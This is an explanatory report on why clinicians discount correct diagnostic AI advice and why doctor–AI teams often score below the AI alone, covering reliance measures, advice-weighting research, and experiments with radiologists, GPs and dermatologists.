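# When clinicians discount correct AI advice, and why doctor–AI teams can do worse than the AI alone

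## What does it mean to discount correct AI advice, and how is it measured?

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes medical information, such as an X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a written case history, and returns a diagnosis or a probability of disease. In most settings researchers have studied, the software advises and a clinician decides. The clinician can accept the advice, reject it, or move part of the way toward it. Clinicians discount correct advice when they give it too little weight or none at all.

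On many diagnostic tasks, an AI working alone makes fewer errors than most of the clinicians it assists. Clinicians who use the AI often make fewer errors than they would unaided, but still more than the AI alone, even though they can see its answers. Interest in the subject comes from repeated findings of this kind. Some of the confusion about them is over terminology, and some is over what a study has to measure to show that doctors ignored good advice.

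### The scores and the comparisons

This report uses three accuracy scores. Unassisted performance is the clinician's accuracy without the AI. Assisted performance is the clinician's accuracy when they see the AI's output before deciding; researchers often call the clinician and AI together the team. AI-alone performance is the accuracy of the AI's output taken as the final answer.

Augmentation means that the assisted clinician does better than the unassisted clinician. Complementarity is a harder test, because the assisted clinician has to do better than both the unassisted clinician and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made the same distinction across 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, calling the two human augmentation and human-AI synergy. They accept that augmentation is sensible to measure where law,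 ethics or safety rules out full automation. But most people who promote human-AI teams have the harder test in mind, since otherwise one could just use the better of the two. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a team on one task and one dataset, so a team can have it by a small margin and lose it on the next batch of patients.

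Accuracy, the share of cases answered correctly, is a crude measure when disease is rare. If 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, a reader who calls every scan clear is 90 percent accurate but finds no cancer. Medical studies therefore split accuracy into sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the reader flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the reader clears. The reader in this example has a sensitivity of 0 percent and a specificity of 100 percent.

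Many diagnostic AIs give a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as a finding. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. An AI with an excellent AUC can still miss a lot of disease if the hospital sets the cut-off too high.

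### An invented example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer the same 1,000 cases. Both are right in 680, only the doctor is right in 60, only the AI is right in 220, and neither is right in 40. The doctor alone gets 740 right, and the AI alone gets 900 right.

Now the doctor answers first, sees the AI's answer, and may change course. Let *a* be the probability that the doctor accepts the AI's advice when only the AI is right, and *b* the probability that the doctor abandons a right answer when only the doctor is right. Assume that nothing changes in the 680 cases where both have the right answer, or in the 40 where neither has it. The team then scores

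680 + 220*a* + 60(1 − *b*).

With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2, the numbers work out like this:

| Who is right at first | Cases | Doctor alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 680 | 680 | 680 | 680 |
| Only the AI | 220 | 0 | 220 | 88 |
| Only the doctor | 60 | 60 | 0 | 48 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total right | 1,000 | 740 | 900 | 816 |

With the AI's advice, the doctor gained 88 right answers and lost 12, a net gain of 76. The team still got 84 fewer answers right than the AI alone, which is the 132 pieces of correct advice the doctor rejected minus the 48 AI errors the doctor caught.

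The team beats the doctor alone when 220*a* is larger than 60*b*, and it beats the AI alone when 60(1 − *b*) is larger than 220(1 − *a*). If *b* = 0.2, the first condition requires *a* above about 0.05 and the second requires *a* above about 0.78. Between those values, the AI improves the doctor's accuracy, but the team is still less accurate than the AI alone. Even a doctor who never gives up a right answer (*b* = 0) would have to accept about 73 percent of the useful advice to beat the AI.

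More trust alone will not make the team score higher than the AI. If the doctor accepts advice equally often whether it is right or wrong, so that *a* equals *b*, the team's score is 740 + 160*a*. This ranges from 740 for a doctor who ignores the AI to 900, the AI's own score, for one who always follows it. Complementarity requires the doctor to tell good advice from bad at least some of the time. A doctor who always could would score 960, but nobody has that ability. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a fairer ceiling, which is the best score possible from combining the information in the person's own predictions with the information in the AI's recommendations.

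In real experiments, too, the team's accuracy can fall between that of people alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone got 55 percent right, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. Researchers could report this as a gain of 14 points over people alone or a loss of 4 points against the AI alone, depending a good deal on what they set out to compare. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reviewed studies that had reported better team performance when the AI's predictions were explained, and found that in every one the AI alone was significantly more accurate than both the human and the team. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in favour of augmentation (the team beating the human alone), but none in favour of synergy (the team beating both the human and the AI), so published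 studies probably overstate how much AI helps.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the answer and cited sources from a system built on a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and could revise their own answers. The published counts imply that, before the physicians saw the AI's answer, both were right in 473 of the 736 decisions, only the physician in 48, only the AI in 171, and neither in 44. The physicians were therefore right 70.8 percent of the time alone, and the AI about 87.5 percent. With the AI's help, the physicians reached 82.6 percent.

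The physicians accepted correct advice in 64.3 percent of the cases where they had been wrong, and gave up a right answer in 35.4 percent of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. The formula predicts 614 right answers from these rates. The actual number was 608, because the formula assumes that physicians keep an answer when the AI agrees with it, and they dropped six such answers that were right. This difference is too small to matter here. With everything else unchanged, the physicians would have had to accept about 85 percent of the correct advice in cases where they had been wrong to outperform the AI. The 35.4 percent figure is based on only 48 decisions, so it is very uncertain.

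### Underreliance and overreliance

Underreliance is keeping a wrong answer when the AI's advice is right, which happens 132 times in the invented example. Overreliance is giving up a right answer when the AI's advice is wrong, which happens 12 times. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) turned these into two rates that many later studies use. Relative AI reliance is *a* in the formula, and relative self-reliance is 1 − *b*.

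Both rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. A cruder method includes them, counting how often the final answer matches the AI's when the AI is right. By that count, a doctor who never looks at the advice is still recorded as following 680 of 900 correct pieces of advice, or 76 percent. The doctor with *a* = 0.4 follows 768 of 900, or 85 percent, despite rejecting most of the correct advice that could have changed the answer. Schemmer and colleagues point out that one cannot know whether such agreement comes from good judgment or mere overlap.

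*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two other common measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the AI's, and weight on advice is how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted). Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right. Leaving aside the 40 cases where neither the doctor nor the AI has the right answer, the doctor in the example switches 100 times and gains 76 right answers. Another doctor could also switch 100 times, 40 to correct advice and 60 to wrong advice, and finish with 720 right answers, fewer than when working alone.

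Researchers also apply the label "underreliance" after they know the right answer, so it doesn't show whether the doctor had good grounds for refusing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists several reasons why people decline advice, including confidence in deciding without it and a considered judgment that the system's advice is inferior. Underreliance rates don't distinguish between these reasons.

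### What a study has to record

To show underreliance, a study must record the clinician's first answer before showing the advice. If the advice is on the screen from the start, a clinician who gives a wrong final answer may have rejected the advice or barely noticed it, and one who gives a correct answer may have already known it.

For experiments that never collected first answers, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance by comparing people who received advice with a control group who did not, case by case. If 40 percent of the control group disagree with the AI on a case and only 25 percent of the advised group do, the advice seems to have moved 15 of every 40 people who would otherwise have disagreed, an acceptance rate of 37.5 percent. This is a reasonable estimate for a group, but it cannot show what any individual doctor did.

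Asking people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice may change how they work. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, could check this because their 51 participants judged the same knee X-rays in two sessions four weeks apart, one with an AI and one without. First answers in the AI session were 60.4 percent correct, the same as answers in the session without AI. The participants were Hungarian high-school students with no medical training, so this is only weak reassurance for hospital studies. People may also improve simply by looking again. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reconsidering, which would have required a group that took a second look without any advice.

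A study also needs the AI's own score on the same cases the clinicians saw, because its accuracy on other cases can mislead. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, a classifier for fake hotel reviews was 86 percent accurate in general, but the researchers picked each participant's 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Participants who got its advice without explanations scored 55.5 percent on their own and 53.9 percent with the AI. Both scores were slightly above the AI's 50 percent on those reviews, but comparing them with 86 percent would make it look as if participants had refused to follow a much better adviser. Using a manufacturer's accuracy figure from another hospital's patients could lead to the same mistake.

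The study also has to score the first answer, the final answer and the AI against one reference standard, meaning the answer it treats as correct. A biopsy can sometimes provide this standard. For most conditions, however, no single error-free test exists, and studies often use a panel of experts instead, as Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) explain in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. For example, syncope (fainting) has no independent test, so in *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist reviewed the uncertain patients using a year of follow-up, and met in person to discuss those they disagreed on. An experiment on radiologists reading chest X-rays with an AI's probabilities also relied on an expert panel.

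Panels are fallible, and the choice of standard can change the result. Baltay and colleagues scored the same decisions about knee osteoarthritis against two standards. Against the labels of the public image collection that had also supplied the AI's training labels, assistance raised accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent. Against a new panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, a gain that was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis. Switching to the new panel also reduced the share of all decisions counted as rejecting correct AI advice from 19.1 to 11.4 percent.

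Some of that shift arose because the second scoring left out 23 of the 50 X-rays, which the panel had judged indeterminate. The AI had seemed most useful on those 23 under the old labels. The new panel is not a gold standard either. Its members' agreement on the exact grade was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the study does not claim that its panel was closer to the truth than the collection's labels. On images like these, a person who overrides "correct" advice may be siding with one group of experts against another.

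## Do doctors give advice less weight when it comes from an AI than from a colleague?

The doctor in the invented example rejected 132 correct pieces of advice from an AI. The doctor may distrust machines, or may hold on to their own opinions whoever the adviser is, in which case they would have rejected much of the same advice from a colleague. To tell these explanations apart, researchers give people identical advice but tell some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The few experiments of this kind with doctors suggest that the stated source affects how doctors rate the advice more than whether they follow it.

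### Weight on advice and the pull of one's own estimate

Most research on advice uses a simple procedure. A person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one. Weight on advice is

(final − first) / (advice − first).

Suppose a general practitioner (GP) first puts a patient's risk of bowel cancer at 10 percent, a risk calculator gives 30 percent, and the GP settles on 16 percent. The GP has moved 6 of the 20 points toward the calculator's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.3. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and researchers usually count the rare results below 0 as 0 and those above 1 as 1. This measure works for probabilities and other numbers. There is no halfway point between two diagnoses, so the closest equivalent is how often the doctor switches to the adviser's answer.

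People usually adjust their estimates too little in response to advice. If the adviser is a randomly chosen peer, neither person is more likely to be right, so it is generally most accurate to average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, put the typical weight at 0.30 to 0.35. They cite a review by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), *Advice taking and decision-making*, for the general finding that people discount advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting. They attributed it to people knowing their own reasons for an estimate but not the adviser's, which makes their own estimate seem better supported.

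Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, tested whether people discount another person's information even when they know everything that person knows. In their first experiment, 500 people in Chennai, India, guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, and earned more for better guesses. Each participant drew some balls and a partner drew others from the same urn. A draw is equally informative whoever makes it, so participants should have given both sets the same weight. After talking with their partners, they responded 54 percent less to the partner's draws than to their own. The gap was 87 percent when the experimenter told participants what the partner had drawn, so poor communication between partners doesn't explain it. In a second experiment, participants sat beside their partners and watched them draw, and still gave those draws 41 percent less weight.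 Hidden reasons can't fully explain this discounting, because participants saw the partner's draws for themselves.

The gap was smaller in a third experiment with 4,489 people online in the UK and the US, who gave a partner's draws 17 percent less weight than their own. The 77 percent who said they had treated both sets of draws the same still gave their partner's 15 percent less weight. The gap fell to 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, when participants no longer had to click a button to make their own draws. So people may favour information partly because they did something to get it. Reading a scan takes a radiologist far more effort than a click. Conlon and colleagues did not study doctors, but they mention medical experts who use AI tools as one setting where the bias might matter. If it does, a doctor could discount an AI's correct advice without having any opinion about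 AI.

### How much weight a more accurate adviser deserves

Averaging is the right policy for two equally accurate people. It is the wrong one when the adviser is better. Suppose a doctor and an AI both estimate patients' risk of a disease, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The doctor is typically off by 10 percentage points and the AI by 5. Squaring these gives error variances of 100 and 25. If the doctor gives the AI's estimate a weight of *w*, the final estimate has an error variance of

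100(1 − *w*)² + 25*w*².

This is smallest when *w* = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. In general, the best weight on the advice is the doctor's error variance divided by the sum of the doctor's and the advice's error variances.

| Weight on the AI's estimate | Error variance | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 100 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 (typical for advice from other people) | 51.25 | 7.2 |
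| 0.5 (average the two) | 31.25 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 (best weight) | 20 | 4.5 |
| 1 (adopt it) | 25 | 5.0 |

A doctor who gives the AI's estimate the usual weight of 0.3 cuts their typical error from 10 points to 7.2, but would do better to adopt the AI's estimate. So would a doctor who averages the two estimates, because averaging beats the AI alone only when the doctor's error variance is less than three times the AI's, and here it is four times as large. In this example, the doctor beats the AI alone only by giving its estimate a weight between 0.6 and 1.

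Now suppose the doctor also asks a colleague, who is as accurate as the doctor and whose errors are unrelated to the doctor's or the AI's. If the doctor averages all three estimates, the typical error is exactly 5 points, the same as the AI's alone. Averaging gives the AI a third of the weight. Giving it two-thirds would minimize the typical error, at about 4.1 points.

The calculation assumes that the doctor's and the AI's errors are unrelated. This tends to overstate how much the doctor's estimate adds, because two readers of the same X-ray will often miss the same things. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI in the two-person example would be 1, and the doctor could not improve on the AI's estimate by averaging in their own.

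So a weight of 0.5 doesn't show that someone has used advice well. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* notes that in experiments with expert advisers, weighting both opinions equally already counts as egocentric discounting, because the adviser is more accurate on average. It also warns that researchers and participants can have different views of the right weight. A doctor who has never seen an AI's error rate on patients like their own can't do the calculation above.

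People give good advisers more weight than poor ones. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports that participants in one of Yaniv and Kleinberger's studies gave poor advisers a weight of 0.26 and good ones 0.52.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called people's reluctance to use algorithms that outperform them "algorithm aversion". As Logg and colleagues describe the experiments, participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and a person's, either their own or another participant's. Although the algorithm was more accurate on average, participants who had seen it make mistakes chose it less often, and they were more forgiving of mistakes by people. Participants who had seen no results either preferred the algorithm or had no clear preference. Logg and colleagues complain,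 with some justification, that later papers cite this work as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback on how the algorithm had performed. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. The advice was the average of many other people's guesses, so Logg and colleagues could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that ran calculations on people's guesses. Participants gave it a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Participants also gave the algorithm more weight when predicting the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation.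 They also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a decision-making society's mailing list, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. These researchers expected participants to give the algorithm 0.14 less weight than people, but participants had given it about 0.11 more.

When participants chose which estimate would decide their bonus, 88 percent picked the algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66 percent picked it over their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be people's attachment to their own judgment. Experiments in which people choose between themselves and a machine can't separate the two.

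People can also give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still make worse use of it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The right weight is about 0.5 for a random peer and, according to Logg and colleagues, 1 for the average of 314 people, so participants underweighted the person's advice by 0.26 and the algorithm's by 0.66.

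The group in these experiments with most in common with doctors was 70 US national security professionals. Logg and colleagues compared them with 301 online participants, who make forecasts for work less often. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probabilities of three events, such as the UK beginning the formal process of leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants again gave more weight to advice when it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or people, less than the 0.3 common in earlier research. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were also less accurate than the online participants'.

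This experiment found that experts resisted advice in general, though it is sometimes read as evidence that they resist algorithms in particular. The evidence that this made them less accurate is thinner, since it comes from three forecasts, and on one of them the advice was badly wrong (it gave a 12 percent chance to an event that happened). The professionals also differed from the online group in age and sex, not only expertise. They were seven years older on average, and 67 of the 70 were men.

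### GPs and a cancer-risk calculator

Doctors don't always discount advice so heavily. Pálfi and colleagues gave 157 UK GPs short descriptions of 20 invented patients with symptoms that could indicate bowel cancer. For each one, the GP estimated how many out of 100 similar patients would have the disease. The GP then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator that the researchers describe as already part of UK GPs' software, and entered a final estimate. GPs who wanted to keep their first number had to retype it, so that nobody would keep it out of laziness.

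The GPs' first estimates were on average 16.5 points away from the calculator's. The GPs then moved their estimates about 10 points toward it, and the mean weight on advice was 0.54, one of the highest in this literature. Only 12 percent of responses had a weight near that mean, between 0.4 and 0.6. In 29 percent of cases the GPs kept their first estimate, and in 27 percent they adopted the calculator's. GPs who were more certain of their first estimate changed it less.

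Half of the GPs also read that the calculator had been built from the records of 2.5 million patients and that it ranked patients with cancer above patients without it about 90 percent of the time (an AUC of about 0.9). In the main analysis, this information made no significant difference to how far they moved their estimates.

By the variance rule, a weight of 0.54 would be about right if the GPs and QCancer were equally accurate. That seems unlikely, because the patient descriptions contained almost nothing that the calculator didn't use, so the GPs had little private knowledge to add. But the patients were invented and had no outcomes, so nobody can check whether moving further toward QCancer's estimates would have made the GPs more accurate. The experiment shows that doctors can take an algorithm seriously. It had no group who received the same numbers from a colleague, so we don't know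 whether they would have taken a specialist more seriously.

### The same chest X-ray advice from an AI and from a radiologist

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how much weight doctors give to advice from an AI and from a colleague. The participants, all working in the US or Canada, were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor reviewed the same eight cases online, with a chest X-ray, a short clinical history, and advice in the form of written findings and a main diagnosis. A senior radiologist helped choose the cases, some of which tested known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart.

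Human experts had prepared all the advice. Half the doctors read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the other half that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that their adviser's record was on par with experts in the field. No doctor saw advice from both, because that might have prompted them to adjust their ratings to fit their views on AI. Each doctor got correct advice in six randomly chosen cases and wrong advice in the other two, where plausible but false findings supported the wrong diagnosis.

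After each case the doctors rated the advice from 1 to 7 on how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. Radiologists, who had the most skill at the task, rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from the AI (0.53 in the study's regression). For the other doctors the gap was 0.22 and not statistically significant.

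Their diagnoses did not show the same pattern as their ratings. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the advice was right. Radiologists did 40 percent better with right advice than with wrong, and the other doctors did 38 percent better.

In Gaube and colleagues' study, doctors could agree with the proposed diagnosis, agree with a slight modification, or reject it and write another. Agreeing counted as correct when the advice was right, and rejecting it counted as correct when the advice was wrong, whatever the doctor wrote instead. The accuracy score therefore measures whether doctors followed the advice. If doctors had been warier of the AI, the group whose advice was labelled as coming from an AI would have rejected more advice of both kinds, and so done worse on the six cases with right advice but better on the two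 with wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues tested for that pattern and found no significant sign of it. They could have missed a small effect, since the result for the label came fairly close to significance among the doctors who weren't radiologists (p = 0.08).

Doctors in both specialties often followed bad advice. In the two cases where the advice gave a wrong diagnosis, 28 percent of radiologists and 42 percent of the other doctors followed it both times. It was rejected both times by 28 percent of radiologists and 17 percent of the other doctors.

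The experiment couldn't measure how much weight the doctors gave the advice, because they saw it from the start and there was no group without advice. The format also made agreement easy, because doctors were asked whether they agreed with a given diagnosis and had to type another if they didn't. The survey took 10 to 15 minutes, and no patient's care depended on it.

### When the advice is always right

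Two years later, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reused the cases and the two labels in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. This time all the advice was correct, and for half of the cases arrows on the X-ray pointed to the abnormality. The analysis covered six of the eight cases.

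Doctors now seemed to favour advice labelled as coming from an AI. In the model that combined both groups, they had about twice the odds of a correct diagnosis when advice without arrows carried the AI label (odds ratio 2.1, p = 0.007). Within each group the gain was smaller and not significant, at 3.2 percentage points for radiologists and 4.2 for the others. Since all the advice was correct, doctors could be wrong only by rejecting it, so these figures mean that they rejected it slightly less often when it was labelled as coming from an AI than when it was labelled as coming from a radiologist.

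Radiologists also no longer rated the AI lower. The paper's abstract states that doctors rated the AI's advice higher than the human's, but the regression results show no significant difference, with gaps of 0.04 points or less in each group. Radiologists felt more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI, by 0.32 points on the seven-point scale.

To look for the reason, Gaube and colleagues compared ratings of correct advice without arrows across the two experiments. The human adviser's ratings were almost identical, at 5.28 in the first and 5.26 in the second. The AI's were 4.96 in the first, where doctors also saw it make mistakes, and 5.28 in the second, where they didn't. This fits Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm more than in a person after seeing it make mistakes. But the two groups of volunteers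 were recruited two years apart, and doctors were not randomly assigned to see errors or not. If the explanation is right, it matters for hospitals, since doctors will see mistakes from any AI they use daily.

### Trust ratings and decisions

In the first chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists rated the AI lower than the human adviser but followed its advice about as often. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings did not reflect what the doctors really thought, perhaps because they gave the answers they felt were expected. A simpler reason may be that doctors with the X-ray on the screen can check whether the diagnosis fits the image, and knowing who gave the advice then adds little.

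Studies of the public also find that the source of advice affects people's opinions of it more than whether they think it should be followed, though patients can't check medical advice as a doctor can. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people rated identical advice as less reliable and less empathic when they thought an AI had written it. The differences were small (about 0.3 standard deviations), and advice from "human + AI" was rated no better than advice from an AI alone. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, the source explained about 3 percent of the variation in how credible people found the advice, but only 1 percent of the variation in whether they thought the person in the story should take it. Even the second question asks for an opinion about someone else's choice. Surveys in which doctors say they distrust AI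 are weak evidence of what they will do with its output.

Doctors who disregard correct AI advice may be discounting it as they would a colleague's, rather than showing an aversion to AI. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) tested examiners on Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct indications from the AI in nearly 16 percent of cases, and the paper offers algorithm aversion as a possible explanation, especially for the experienced examiners. That may be true, but the 16 percent figure can't establish it, because people also discount what other people tell them. Participants in Conlon and colleagues' study ignored much of what their human partners had found. Evidence of aversion would have to show that examiners disregard the same indications less often when they come from another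 endoscopist.

Comparing doctors' responses to advice labeled as coming from an AI or a colleague doesn't show whether they give a very accurate AI enough weight. Gaube and colleagues described both advisers as equally good, so doctors who treated them alike were right to do so. According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people take more advice from a human or an AI when they think it has more expertise, and their judgment of an AI's expertise depends partly on the company behind it. Doctors with no bias against AI could still adjust too little for its accuracy. With the error rates in the table above, a doctor who gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.5, as an equally skilled colleague's advice would deserve, would show no bias against AI but would still be less accurate than the AI alone.

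## How do radiologists combine an AI's probability with their own reading?

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured how much weight 227 professional radiologists gave to an AI's predictions when reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them. Radiologists who saw its predictions shifted their own estimates toward them, but on average they became no more accurate.

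Agarwal and colleagues argue that the AI's predictions failed to help because radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent evidence, even though the predictions came from the same X-rays the radiologists were reading. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the predictions failed to help.

### The experiment

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. For each patient, the radiologist used sliders to give the probability of various findings, and said whether to treat or follow up. The main results cover the two broad findings for which the AI also gave a probability. One is airspace opacity, a patch in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood. The other is cardiomediastinal abnormality, a problem with the heart or the central part of the chest around it.

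The AI was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It uses only the image, but radiologists usually also have a clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results, which can change the diagnosis. For example, a patch on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history, or with both.

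Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so comparing a group with the AI to a group without it would have required a very large and expensive sample. Instead, every radiologist worked under all four conditions, in one of three designs.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 under each condition |
| Washout | 33 | Read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart |
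| Before and after | 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it |

The single-reading design can't show how a radiologist changes their mind about a case, because nobody saw a case twice. The washout design can, and its two-week gaps gave radiologists time to forget what they had seen. The gaps seem to have worked, because an AI prediction changed radiologists' estimates while it was on the screen but had no detectable effect in a later session. In the before-and-after design, radiologists couldn't remember the AI's prediction during the unassisted reading because they hadn't seen it yet. But this design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look, a limitation Chanda and colleagues acknowledged in their own study. The average effects of the AI were similar in all three designs.

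Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's performance, saw its output on 50 example X-rays, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16 percent thought the AI was inaccurate. In two of the designs, a random subset could win a $120 bonus, with better chances the closer their probabilities were to the reference standard. The rule gave them the best chance of winning if they reported their honest best estimate. The bonus did not significantly change the results.

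Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years of experience, set the reference standard. They read every case with the X-ray and the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50 percent. Accuracy here means agreement with this panel. By that measure, the participants did as well as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, so they don't seem to have been unusually weak or careless.

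### Radiologists followed the AI part of the way and gained nothing on average

The AI had an AUC of 0.85. Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical formula to combine each radiologist's unassisted probability with the AI's. The combination had an AUC of 0.88, higher than 86 percent of the radiologists achieved. So the radiologists' probabilities contained information that the AI's didn't, but an ideal combination would have done only slightly better than the AI alone.

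When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3 percent, and they took about 4 percent longer on each case.

Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's answer, which was 1 if the finding was present and 0 if it was absent. This distance averaged 0.226 when radiologists had only the X-ray. Clinical history reduced it by 4.0 percent. The AI's predictions raised it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, which makes an average improvement of more than about 2 percent unlikely. The study found no augmentation on average, and therefore no complementarity.

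The average combines gains on some cases with losses on others. When the AI gave a probability close to zero, indicating confidence that a finding was absent, seeing it made radiologists more accurate. When the AI gave a probability in the middle of the range, indicating uncertainty, seeing it made them less accurate and led to more wrong decisions about follow-up.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the radiologists' own unassisted probabilities. The AI helped when radiologists were unsure and hurt when they were confident that a finding was absent. This pattern is harder to interpret, because a radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice won't give exactly the same probability. Some very low first readings will be low by chance, and the second readings will tend to be higher even without the AI. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because that prediction doesn't change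 between readings.

The scoring method could also make a useful but uncertain AI look harmful. Suppose ten X-rays each have a 30 percent chance of showing a finding, and three of them do. A radiologist who reports 30 percent every time has an average deviation of 0.42, while one who always reports 0 percent has an average deviation of 0.30. Because false certainty gets a better score, an AI that made radiologists appropriately less certain could worsen their scores.

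The scoring method may explain part of the decline in follow-up decisions, but it can't explain all of it. From the radiologists' choices, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the typical radiologist considers a missed finding about twice as bad as a false alarm. Such a radiologist should recommend follow-up whenever the probability is above one in three, even though many of these recommendations will count as wrong. But Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that, on the same deviation measure, a reader who correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own reading would have become more accurate, including in the uncertain range where the real radiologists got worse.

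### What correct updating requires

Bayes' rule for combining evidence is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a finding are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, so a probability of 30 percent means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. The likelihood ratio of new evidence is how many times as often that evidence turns up in patients who have the finding as in patients who don't. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. Economists call someone who follows this rule a Bayesian.

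Suppose a radiologist reads an X-ray and puts the probability of airspace opacity at 30 percent, which is odds of 0.43. The AI then gives a prediction that it makes four times as often for patients with the finding as for patients without it, so the prediction alone has a likelihood ratio of 4. But both readings are based partly on the same faint shadow, which the radiologist has already counted in the 30 percent. Among patients whose X-rays look like this to the radiologist, the AI makes this prediction only twice as often when the finding is present as when it is absent. The correct ratio is therefore 2, which gives odds of 0.86 and a probability of 46 percent. Using 4 gives odds of 1.71 and a probability of 63 percent.

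Agarwal and colleagues describe radiologists' updating with an equation they adapted from the economist David Grether. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log(the AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log-odds before seeing the AI.

A radiologist gives weight *b* to the AI's evidence and weight *d* to their own reading. A Bayesian has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio for the AI's prediction that accounts for what the radiologist has already seen. Automation neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*. Signal dependence neglect means using the likelihood ratio for the AI's prediction alone, as if the prediction were unrelated to the radiologist's own reading.

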